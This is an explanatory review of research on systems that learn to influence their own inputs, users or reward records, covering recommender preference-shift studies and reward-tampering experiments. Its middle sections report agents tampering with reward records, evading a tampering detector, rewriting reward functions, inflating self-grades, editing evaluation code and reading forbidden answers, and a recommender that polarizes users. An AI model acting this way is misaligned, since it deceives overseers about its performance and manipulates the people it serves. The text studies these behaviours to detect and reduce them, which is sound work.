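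*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, diagrams the training process itself. In one task, a language model writes test cases for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model for the sum of both steps. A path therefore runs from the model's first action through the test cases to the program's score, and the model can raise that score by writing tests that are too easy. If training instead scores each action separately, using an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, the path from the tests to the program's score no longer affects the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the control incentive over all later states and rewards. But the overseer's approval is still on a path from the action to the score, so the model keeps an incentive to make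 a human overseer believe that its action will turn out well.

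## Testing whether a learning algorithm acts on the incentive

A causal diagram can show that an objective may reward influence, but not whether a particular learning algorithm will learn to exert it. Researchers can test whether it does by running the algorithm in a small simulated world where influence increases its reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published the first tests of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020).

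Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behavior. If a crash-prediction model is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its input data shifts, but the model didn't cause the shift. A model that warns drivers of imminent collisions does cause a shift, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less often, which is the purpose of the product. A news recommender can cause less welcome shifts by changing its readers' interests or driving some readers away.

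### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise the learner's performance. They call the incentive *revealed* if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behavior.

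Suppose some readers of a news site click unpredictably. The recommender would be more accurate if they left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. A recommender that learns only from whether each prediction was right isn't rewarded for a reader's later absence, so the incentive stays hidden. The site's engineers may unintentionally reveal the incentive if they start training twenty recommenders side by side and keep those with the best accuracy at the end of each month. Even then, a recommender may not act on the incentive, perhaps because it can't predict which articles make people leave.

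When a recommender doesn't influence its readers, it is therefore hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden from it or it just needs more training. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A prediction task that rewards a bad guess

In one unit test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the learner's guess for one particular number exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, so the learner can reduce its later error by making a worse guess now.

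If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for one number has a lower total error, about 1.25 on that number and none on the other, even though it gives a wrong answer at every step.

Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. It always moves each guess toward zero, because that lowers the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it compares their performance, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Here it compared the learners' errors at the last step of each interval. A learner whose guesses had risen above 0.5 had a lower error by then, so the method copied it.

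Learners often failed the test when populations were large, because a large population is more likely to contain a learner that has strayed far from zero. Short intervals also made failure more likely, because selection happened more often. Performance was measured by squared error both with and without selection, so a developer who checked only the objective would have missed the difference.

### A dilemma against one's past self

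The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point from the next. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting, even though it ends up with less reward overall. The test checks whether a learner meant to ignore future rewards does so. This matters because developers can try to remove incentives for influence by having a system maximize only short-term reward.

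A standard reinforcement learning method passed the test, but when population-based training adjusted the same method, the learners often cooperated. One cause was that selection acted on a longer time scale than the learners. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the learner's total reward over each interval. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

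Population-based training, however, produced some cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One of them then defects and scores ½, so selection copies it over another learner. In the next round, both defect. The original defector scores −½ because its own last action was defection, while the copy scores ½ because it has taken over an environment in which the last action was cooperation. Each defector has one good round and then falls behind the learners that kept cooperating. Because a learner's current action is correlated with its previous one, selection can favor cooperation without taking future rewards into account.

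The same correlation can affect Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with no population and no outer loop. If the learner's previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But its actions come in runs, and it mostly gets −½ during a run of defections and 0 during a run of cooperation. The two estimates can end up almost equal, and in three of five runs of the experiment the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

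Q-learning failed less often in a larger set of experiments, in 10 of 30 runs. To get these failures, Krueger and colleagues had to start the learner as if it had just cooperated and give it one artificial memory of being punished for repeated defection. Without this start, it always learned to defect. Some failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so a method with no outer loop can settle into this behavior, though the experiment gives no reason to think it commonly does.

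### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still improves the next round in that copy, but another learner gets the benefit. This weakens selection for learners that cooperate.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. Cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with only ten learners and selection at every step. For Q-learning, context swapping prevented majority cooperation in every run.

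### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests have no users, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Showing a type of article always increases the reader's interest in it. Readers become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender learns to predict clicks.

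To measure the change in interests, Krueger and colleagues took the cosine distance between a reader type's initial and current interests:

1 − cos(angle between the two lists of interests)

A type whose interest shifts from an even split between two topics to only one of them has moved by 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. They measured the change in the user base with the KL divergence between the reader types' current and initial shares of the readership:

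Σ current share × ln(current share / initial share)

If ten equally common types are reduced to a single type, this comes to ln 10, or about 2.3. The simulated readership typically collapsed to one type within a few hundred steps.

Some shift was certain in this world because, under its rules, every recommendation affected users' interests and loyalty. The experiment tested whether selection would increase that shift. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, interests and the user base changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

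Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy, because a more accurate recommender puts more interesting articles at the top, which makes readers more loyal by the rules of the simulation. Faster change alone therefore wouldn't show that selection had revealed an incentive. Recommenders trained with selection caused more shift than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The proposed explanation is that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

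The extra shift also depended on the settings. It appeared when the simulated readership began as a roughly even mix and changed faster than readers' interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation extremely crude, and it can't show how large the shift would be on a real news site.

Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the news site start out identical, but their readers soon diverge, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. Swapping did not significantly change the shift with selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning.

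### Agents that can reach the recorded reward

The learners in these tests could change what they would have to predict or whom they would serve, but they could not alter the program that recorded their rewards. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, built at DeepMind, in which an agent can alter the record of its feedback. The agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks stores its feedback. The agent can bump into the blocks or move them like any other object. Researchers can compare the value the program wrote with the value the agent later read.

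A mismatch doesn't prove that training encouraged tampering, because an agent can knock a block over by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to protect the record. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline agent on both corruption of the record and real performance.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues made that comparison in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10. The return in the table is the agent's true score for apples, regardless of what the blocks recorded.

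| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action (two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Rewards delivered outside the simulated world | 6% | 14.8 |

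The agent in the last row gained nothing by disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so a 6% rate in another agent is no evidence of an incentive. A rate of 78% is strong evidence, even though that rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

The detector had looked reliable beforehand, flagging 98% of episodes from an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained with the detector's penalty learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Testing a detector on agents that never trained against it can greatly overstate how well it will work in training.

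*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) is a more recent, small-scale example. Agents had to find a key and open a door, with help from an internal reward that an automated search had discovered. All 20 training runs solved the task, but only 4 of 20 did when the agents had a free action that reset this reward signal. These agents used the reset dozens of times per episode and learned less well than agents trained on the task's reward alone, although that comparison used different random seeds and wasn't part of the planned statistical test.

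### Language models that grade themselves

Denison and colleagues (2024) extended this question to language models. They trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat on, and some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that this happened less than 1% of the time in tasks held out from training. Retraining the models to behave properly didn't eliminate the behavior. The review also notes that the sequence of tasks was artificial and may not resemble anything that arises in normal training.

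In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave models a much simpler way to control the record. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions and then graded their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. The two conditions were otherwise the same, so any extra grade inflation in the first must come from the grade's effect on the reward.

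On summaries, the average grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it wasn't. Control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but their accuracy measure may explain part of it, because it counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and good summaries can score well below 1.

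The gap was only about 0.20 when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In both this task and arithmetic, the gap was near zero or negative when the grade had no effect on the reward. Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the task. One model got about 75% of its arithmetic right while still overgrading itself.

Further training doesn't necessarily correct a model that already exploits its reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned simple grid worlds into text and recorded both the reward the model could see and a hidden score for safe behavior. In several worlds, frontier models earned high visible rewards and low hidden scores without any training in those worlds. Reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters didn't fix this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe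 one. In one world the models got high safety scores, but only because they misunderstood the environment. Krueger and colleagues wanted their unit tests to avoid this ambiguity, since a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it is confused.

### What current agents do when they can change the score

Most recent tests give an already trained model a task, along with files it could misuse, and count how often it misuses them, without training it further. This measures habits the model acquired in earlier training, so a high rate doesn't show which part of that training produced them.

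In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had language models improve machine learning programs in a workspace that also contained the evaluation code. They compared each agent's reported score with the score from an untouched copy of that code. Agents that were not told to cheat changed the evaluation in half of the episodes, and the reported scores tended to be too high. None of the agents read the test data during training. Scoring the agents with the untouched copy kept tampering from affecting the result, but the typical run took 25 to 31% longer.

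Both models were small and open, and each edited the evaluation in 50% of episodes. The study pooled equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs, so one design may have edited the evaluation every time and the other never. If so, the 50% rate reflects the agent designs more than the behavior of language models.

Self-improving agents, which repeatedly rewrite the code around a language model, have even more access to their own scores. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit published runs of five such systems. The auditor reported tampering in 18% of rewrites for the system with the lowest rate and 85% for the one with the highest. In trials with planted edits, it found 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6% of their harmless counterparts. But these rates of tampering cover much more than altered scores, because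 the paper also counts missing components and wrongly attributed results, whether or not they improved the score.

A model's cheating rate on one benchmark can't be used as an estimate of its rate on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two existing tests. The models cheated in 78 to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the specification, and in at most 2% on EvilGenie. *EvilGenie* (2025) counts editing the test files as cheating, so its detectors detected these models changing how they were scored in no more than 2% of attempts.

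A benchmark by Roth and colleagues measures whether agents read planted solutions or tests in a folder marked as off limits. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol read them in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general instruction and was 16.3% with the explicit ban. Reading the answers makes a score misleading but does not alter the record itself.

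Information about the scoring can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% wrote such code anyway. When single agents were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) did.

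Newer models don't consistently cheat more or less than older ones. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined coding tasks that several generations of models had passed and counted those with confirmed cheating. For Anthropic's models, the share rose from 24% with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the decline came from models no longer retrieving reference solutions that were accessible from the test environment. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the decline to better alignment, because the solutions may have been easier to reach in some test runs than in others.

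## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts in recommender systems

Before replacing its recommender, a company would ideally learn how the new one will change people's tastes. A simulation like Krueger and colleagues' news site can't show this, because the researchers wrote the rules for how its users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose learning those rules from logs of how people used earlier recommenders. The company could then try the new recommender on simulated users and train it to avoid causing suspicious changes in their tastes. Carroll and colleagues have so far tested the method only on logs from simulated users.

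### Inferring preferences from clicks

The method describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences by another list, u. The item's engagement value for that user is the dot product x·u, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the first number stands for crime and the second for sport. For a reader with preferences (0.6, 0.8), a pure crime story, (1, 0), has an engagement value of 0.6, and a pure sports story, (0, 1), has a value of 0.8.

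The logs contain the slates, which are the sets of items each user saw, and the user's choice from each slate. They don't contain preferences. The method therefore needs a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit model:

P(user picks x) ∝ share of x in the slate × e^(β x·u)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like best. If the slate is half crime and half sport and β is 4, the reader picks crime 31% of the time. If β is 1, a reader who picks crime 31% of the time cares about almost nothing but sport, with preferences of about (0.18, 0.98). The method's estimate of people's tastes therefore depends on the choice model, which Carroll and colleagues assume the developer knows. They considered Baum-Welch, an established algorithm that jointly learns how a hidden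 state changes and how it produces observations. But it requires the number of dimensions of the user's internal state, which nobody knows, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways than it allows.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns how preferences change. Its input is the user's slates and choices so far. Its output is a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible u. The choice model turns this belief into a prediction of the next choice:

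P(choice | history, next slate) = Σ_u P(choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

Suppose the network assigns 50% probability to each of two preferences, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, 0.28). With the same slate and a β of 4, the first kind of reader picks crime 31% of the time and the second 94%, so the predicted rate is 62%. If people with similar histories pick crime 80% of the time, training on their choices shifts probability toward the second kind, without the network ever receiving anyone's true preferences.

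### Trying out a recommender before launch

To forecast a new recommender's effect on an existing user, the program starts with that user's log. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender picks a slate, and the program samples a choice from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the slate and the choice to the log and repeats this for each step of the forecast. Averaging many runs gives the likely distribution of preferences at each future step.

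The new recommender may create histories unlike any in the logs, and the network's predictions for those histories could be poor. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs would come from many different recommenders and so cover enough cases. Logs from a company that has only ever ranked items by predicted clicks would cover fewer.

Existing users pose another problem, because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. If the old recommender has pushed someone to an extreme, a forecast that starts today may show no further shift. The method therefore includes a second network that works backward from later choices to estimate the user's initial preferences. A third network starts from that estimate and simulates how the user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts. One likely reason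 is that the backward step estimates initial preferences but not the rest of the user's internal state, such as what they expected to see.

### Distance from a safe shift

A forecast doesn't settle whether a change is bad. Instead of trying to define bad changes, Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they have some trust in, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They use the two baselines discussed earlier, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The distance from a safe shift is

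D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t(policy) − x_t·u_t(safe)]

where x_t is the item the user picks at step t under the new policy. At each step, the formula compares the item's value under the user's current preferences with its value under the safe ones.

The reader began with preferences of (0.6, 0.8), which became (0.96, 0.28) after some months with the recommender. With random recommendations, they would have become (0.8, 0.6), because the murder trial was in the news anyway. The recommender can now offer a pure crime story, (1, 0), or a report on a footballer's trial, (0.8, 0.6).

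| Value of the story under | Crime story | Footballer's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Initial preferences | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Random-feed preferences | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2.36 | 2.90 |

A click on the crime story adds 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 to the distance from the reader's initial preferences and 0.16 to the distance from the random-feed preferences. A click on the trial report reduces these distances by 0.02 and 0.06, respectively.

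Training then maximizes

engagement − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. Substituting the formula for D and collecting terms gives, for each step,

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u(policy) + ν₁ x·u(initial) + ν₂ x·u(random)

The penalized objective is therefore a weighted average of how three versions of the user would value the same item. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight, which amounts to maximizing the sum in the table's last row. A recommender that wants only immediate engagement offers the crime story, by 0.96 to 0.94, while the penalized one offers the footballer's trial. (The paper's pseudocode adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it. Anyone who copied it literally would reward the shifts.)

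D can be negative, and it can be zero even when preferences have changed completely, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If a reader goes from caring only about crime, (1, 0), to caring only about sport, (0, 1), a story that is equal parts of both has a value of 0.71 before and after, so D is zero. The penalty discourages items that the user would value less under the comparison preferences. It discourages changing the user only to the extent that the change comes with such items.

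### A population with something to exploit

To check estimated preferences against true ones, Carroll and colleagues simulated the users too. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and users' preferences started near 130°. They then changed according to a rule from an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to get. The method had no access to this rule. Users expected the next slate to be an exaggerated version of the current one. After a slate with 60% crime and 40% sport, for example, a user would expect about 77% crime next time.

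The users' consistency, β, also depended on their preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. More consistent users pick items they value more highly, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences to 270°, even though nothing in the simulation made those preferences better for them.

The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half of the 10,000 trajectories, the recommender showed slates that concentrated on a randomly chosen type of content. In the other half, it showed the full range of content 80% of the time, just as the random recommender would. The network therefore had plenty of relevant data to estimate the effect of random recommendations, and its estimate looked similar to the true result.

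With random recommendations, most users drifted toward 80°. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove them to the other peak and concentrated them there. A short-term recommender, which maximized only the next step's engagement, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

All recommenders in the following table trained directly on the simulated users, and their scores use the simulation's true rules. Each score is the total over a trajectory, averaged across 1,000 trajectories.

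| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but people chose items that would have had no value to them under their initial preferences. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by 30%, a drop the paper describes as slight. A business might object, since the plain short-term recommender got more engagement than the penalized long-term one and needed no model of how users change.

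The penalized short-term recommender got more engagement than the unpenalized one, although its objective gave engagement less weight. Carroll and colleagues call its behavior somewhat arbitrary, because it optimized the penalized objective one step at a time without accounting for where this would lead users.

### Replacing the true users with the learned model

A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences directly, and might not want to train an unfinished recommender on those users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-term experiments with the learned model, using it both to score recommenders and to train new ones.

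| Long-term recommender | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the simulated users, penalized | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the learned model, penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Within each pair, the estimates correctly put the penalized recommender well ahead. Training in the learned model worked almost as well as training on the users, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 16.05.

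But the estimates made the unpenalized recommenders look better than they were. For the one trained on the simulated users, the learned model underestimated engagement (5.58 instead of 7.49), so the error in the recommender's favor came entirely from the two distance terms. The model estimated the distance from users' initial preferences at 4.30 instead of 7.57, and the distance from the random-feed preferences at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. A company that relied on these estimates and set a limit of 5 on each distance would have approved this recommender.

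The largest overestimate was for the unpenalized recommender trained in the learned model, whose estimated sum was more than twice the true one. The estimates also ranked the two penalized recommenders in the wrong order, placing the one trained in the learned model slightly ahead although it was slightly worse for the users. A recommender that trains against a model of users can benefit from the model's mistakes, just as a chatbot can exploit errors in a reward model. The estimates could still separate a very good recommender from a very bad one, but they were less reliable for choosing between similar ones.

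### How much the scores prove

Penalized training maximizes the same sum that rose to 16.05, so the rise shows that the training worked, not that the users were better off. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge between several reasonable definitions of value, which they consider better than using engagement alone. As separate evidence, they plot the users' preferences, which stayed closer to both baselines under the penalized recommender. Whether this was good for the users depends on whether the baselines themselves were good for them.

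Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to shift users' preferences. If consistency had been the same all around the circle, moving users to 270° would not have produced this gain. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce a strong incentive to change users, but it does not estimate how common such incentives are. The simulated users also had to choose an item from every slate and could not leave the site.

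With real users, a developer could check predicted clicks but not inferred preferences. In the simulation, the method still worked with a moderately wrong choice model, but a worse model led to worse results. Wrong choice models also predicted held-out clicks less accurately, so a developer could look for a better model by comparing click predictions. However, different beliefs about preferences can produce exactly the same predicted choices, and this check can't distinguish between them. Real preferences may also depend on users' beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to learn.

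The random recommender is itself a feed, and in the simulation it moved users from around 130° toward 80°. The method treats that movement as natural. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* shows how far such a feed can move users. In this earlier simulation, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) gave a user a separate level of interest in each of 100 items and had five recommenders show five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Each click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and each ignored recommendation changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

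The user's interests moved steadily away from their starting point with all five recommenders. They moved most slowly with random recommendations and fastest with a recommender that had information about which items would change the user most quickly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that if repeated exposure pushes people to extremes, a recommender can only speed this up or slow it down, unless it stops repeating items. A steadily growing supply of new items stopped the drift under random recommendations. When random recommendations do cause drift, comparing a recommender with the random baseline leaves out the change that both cause.

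The initial-preferences baseline has the opposite fault, since it also counts changes that the recommender didn't cause. The random baseline avoids this only if the learned model can predict such changes from the user's history.

### A recommender that polarizes people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, ran a simulation with a less obvious route to higher engagement. A recommender picked 30 political posts for each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each post from the opposing side made a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplified a finding from social media research that seeing many posts from the other side can strengthen people's own views.

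One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. If those chances stayed the same, 30 left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks. If seeing eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing posts would get an average of 17.3 clicks, with 0.8 from the right-wing posts and 16.5 from the left-wing posts.

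The Q-learning recommender learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it tested which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing content in the second quarter and left-wing content in the second half, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, since their preferences couldn't be shifted this way. It also used the strategy on users outside the training population.

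A much cruder recommender earned a similar reward. It picked posts at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It may have polarized some users, but only by accident. Yet retraining the Q-learning recommender several times led to the same manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because the algorithm settled on manipulation even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. Developers also have some reason for optimism, since giving up the strategy would have reduced engagement only slightly.

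They also propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence on users. The test compares the recommender's policy with the one that the same learning process would produce in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the original policy exploits its influence. Researchers can apply this test without judging which preferences are natural or safe, but they need a simulator in which they can switch off the effect of recommendations on users, and therefore some model of that effect.

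### Using real records

Later work has used more real data. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) benchmarked recommenders on both synthetic and real datasets and scored manipulation and preference shift separately. A recommender with a high click rate did not necessarily capture users' initial preferences better. *Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) models browsing as a random walk guided by recommendations and allows users to respond differently to the same recommendations.

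*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) offer an alternative to the random feed. Both simulations have an adjustable adoption rate, the share of choices that follow the recommender. At a rate of zero, the simulated users choose everything for themselves, which is closer to having no recommender at all. However, the 2025 simulation fits its model of user choice to six months of real data. If the people in that data were already using a recommender, the simulated users' choices may still reflect its influence.

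Researchers can also use real data to test the assumption that developers know how people choose. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) used the film ratings of 2,461 people on MovieLens from 2008 to 2010. They trained five recommenders on the first year and simulated the next two years, month by month, with 14 choice models. Some models took the top two recommendations, others picked at random, and others favored items near the top of the list to varying degrees. Ungruh and colleagues then compared the simulated choices with the films people had actually rated.

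No single choice model was the best match for more than about a quarter of users. Even with the most accurate combination of recommender and choice model, the simulation picked a film the person rated that month in only about 4% of months. Exact matches were bound to be rare, since people rated about two films a month out of nearly 14,000. The simulated and real genre mixes were much more similar, scoring up to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is identical. But both mixes included the same year of earlier ratings, and even random recommendations reached 0.86.

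Giving each person the choice model that had suited them best improved the genre score only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 at best. This gain may be overstated, because Ungruh and colleagues selected each person's model using the same two years on which they tested it, although with a different recommender.

Most of these choice models depend on an item's position in the list, so the study doesn't directly test the formula that Carroll and colleagues used, but it does cast doubt on using one formula for everybody. If a reader always clicks on the top story out of habit, a method that ignores position will infer that the reader prefers whatever the recommender puts first. It could then report that a new recommender had shifted the reader's preferences when only the ranking had changed. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) offers a way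 to learn the choice rule from data, but researchers would still have to separate changes in taste from such habits.

The same researchers found similar problems with children's music listening. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025) compares simulated listening with real records over time and questions whether assumptions about behavior are a reliable basis for modeling users.

Researchers can also look for signs of influence in real records, without simulating anyone. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) used Amazon book data to examine whether it had become harder over time for people to change their preferences. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is meant to capture how much effort such a change takes. The study reports no "smoking gun" for manipulation. It recommends finding measures that cover the whole population, because Barrier-to-Exit isn't defined for every user. It also suggests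 audits in which researchers create fake profiles and control what those profiles click on.

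## Measuring influence on real users of recommender systems

Researchers can't tell from logs alone whether a recommender changed its users' tastes or only matched their existing ones, because both can produce the same clicks. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on a study that tried to separate users' tastes from YouTube's recommendations. Co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. This suggests that users' own choices account for much of the radical content they watch, but it doesn't rule out that earlier recommendations helped shape their tastes.

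A randomized experiment randomly assigns each user to one of two recommenders. With enough users, the two groups start out with nearly the same tastes, and an outside event, such as a murder trial that interests everyone in crime, will affect both. A large difference between the groups later is therefore probably due to the recommenders.

### A holdback at Netflix

Netflix periodically keeps a small random group of subscribers on an old version of its recommender, which is called a holdback. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a 60-day holdback experiment with 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the old version while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the experiment. The second group watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.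 The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title was also 0.5% higher in this group. All of the researchers worked for Netflix.

Netflix trains its recommender on plays and thumbs ratings, so this experiment measured the feedback signal, but not whether people's tastes changed. Subscribers may have watched more because the new recommender found better titles for them, or because two months of its recommendations had changed what they liked. Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which tastes are fixed and only the recommendations change.

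### Separating lasting changes from immediate ones

Google faced a similar problem with the ads on its search pages. People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general, but this change is small and slow compared with the immediate effect of showing different ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolates the learned change. Two groups first get the same ads, to check that they behave alike. They then get different ads, usually for about three months. Finally, in the post-period, both groups get the same ads again. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

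In an invented example, a news site shows half of its readers extra crime stories for three months and counts clicks on crime stories per 100 visits.

| Group | Before | Last week of the treatment | Post-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual page throughout | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Extra crime stories for three months | 40 | 90 | 52 |
| Gap | 0 | 50 | 10 |

During the treatment, the second group clicks 50 more times per 100 visits than the first. Once everyone is back on the usual page, the gap falls to 10 clicks, which is the learned change. The other 40 came from having more crime stories to click on. A new court trial in the post-period raises both groups' clicks, so it doesn't affect the gap.

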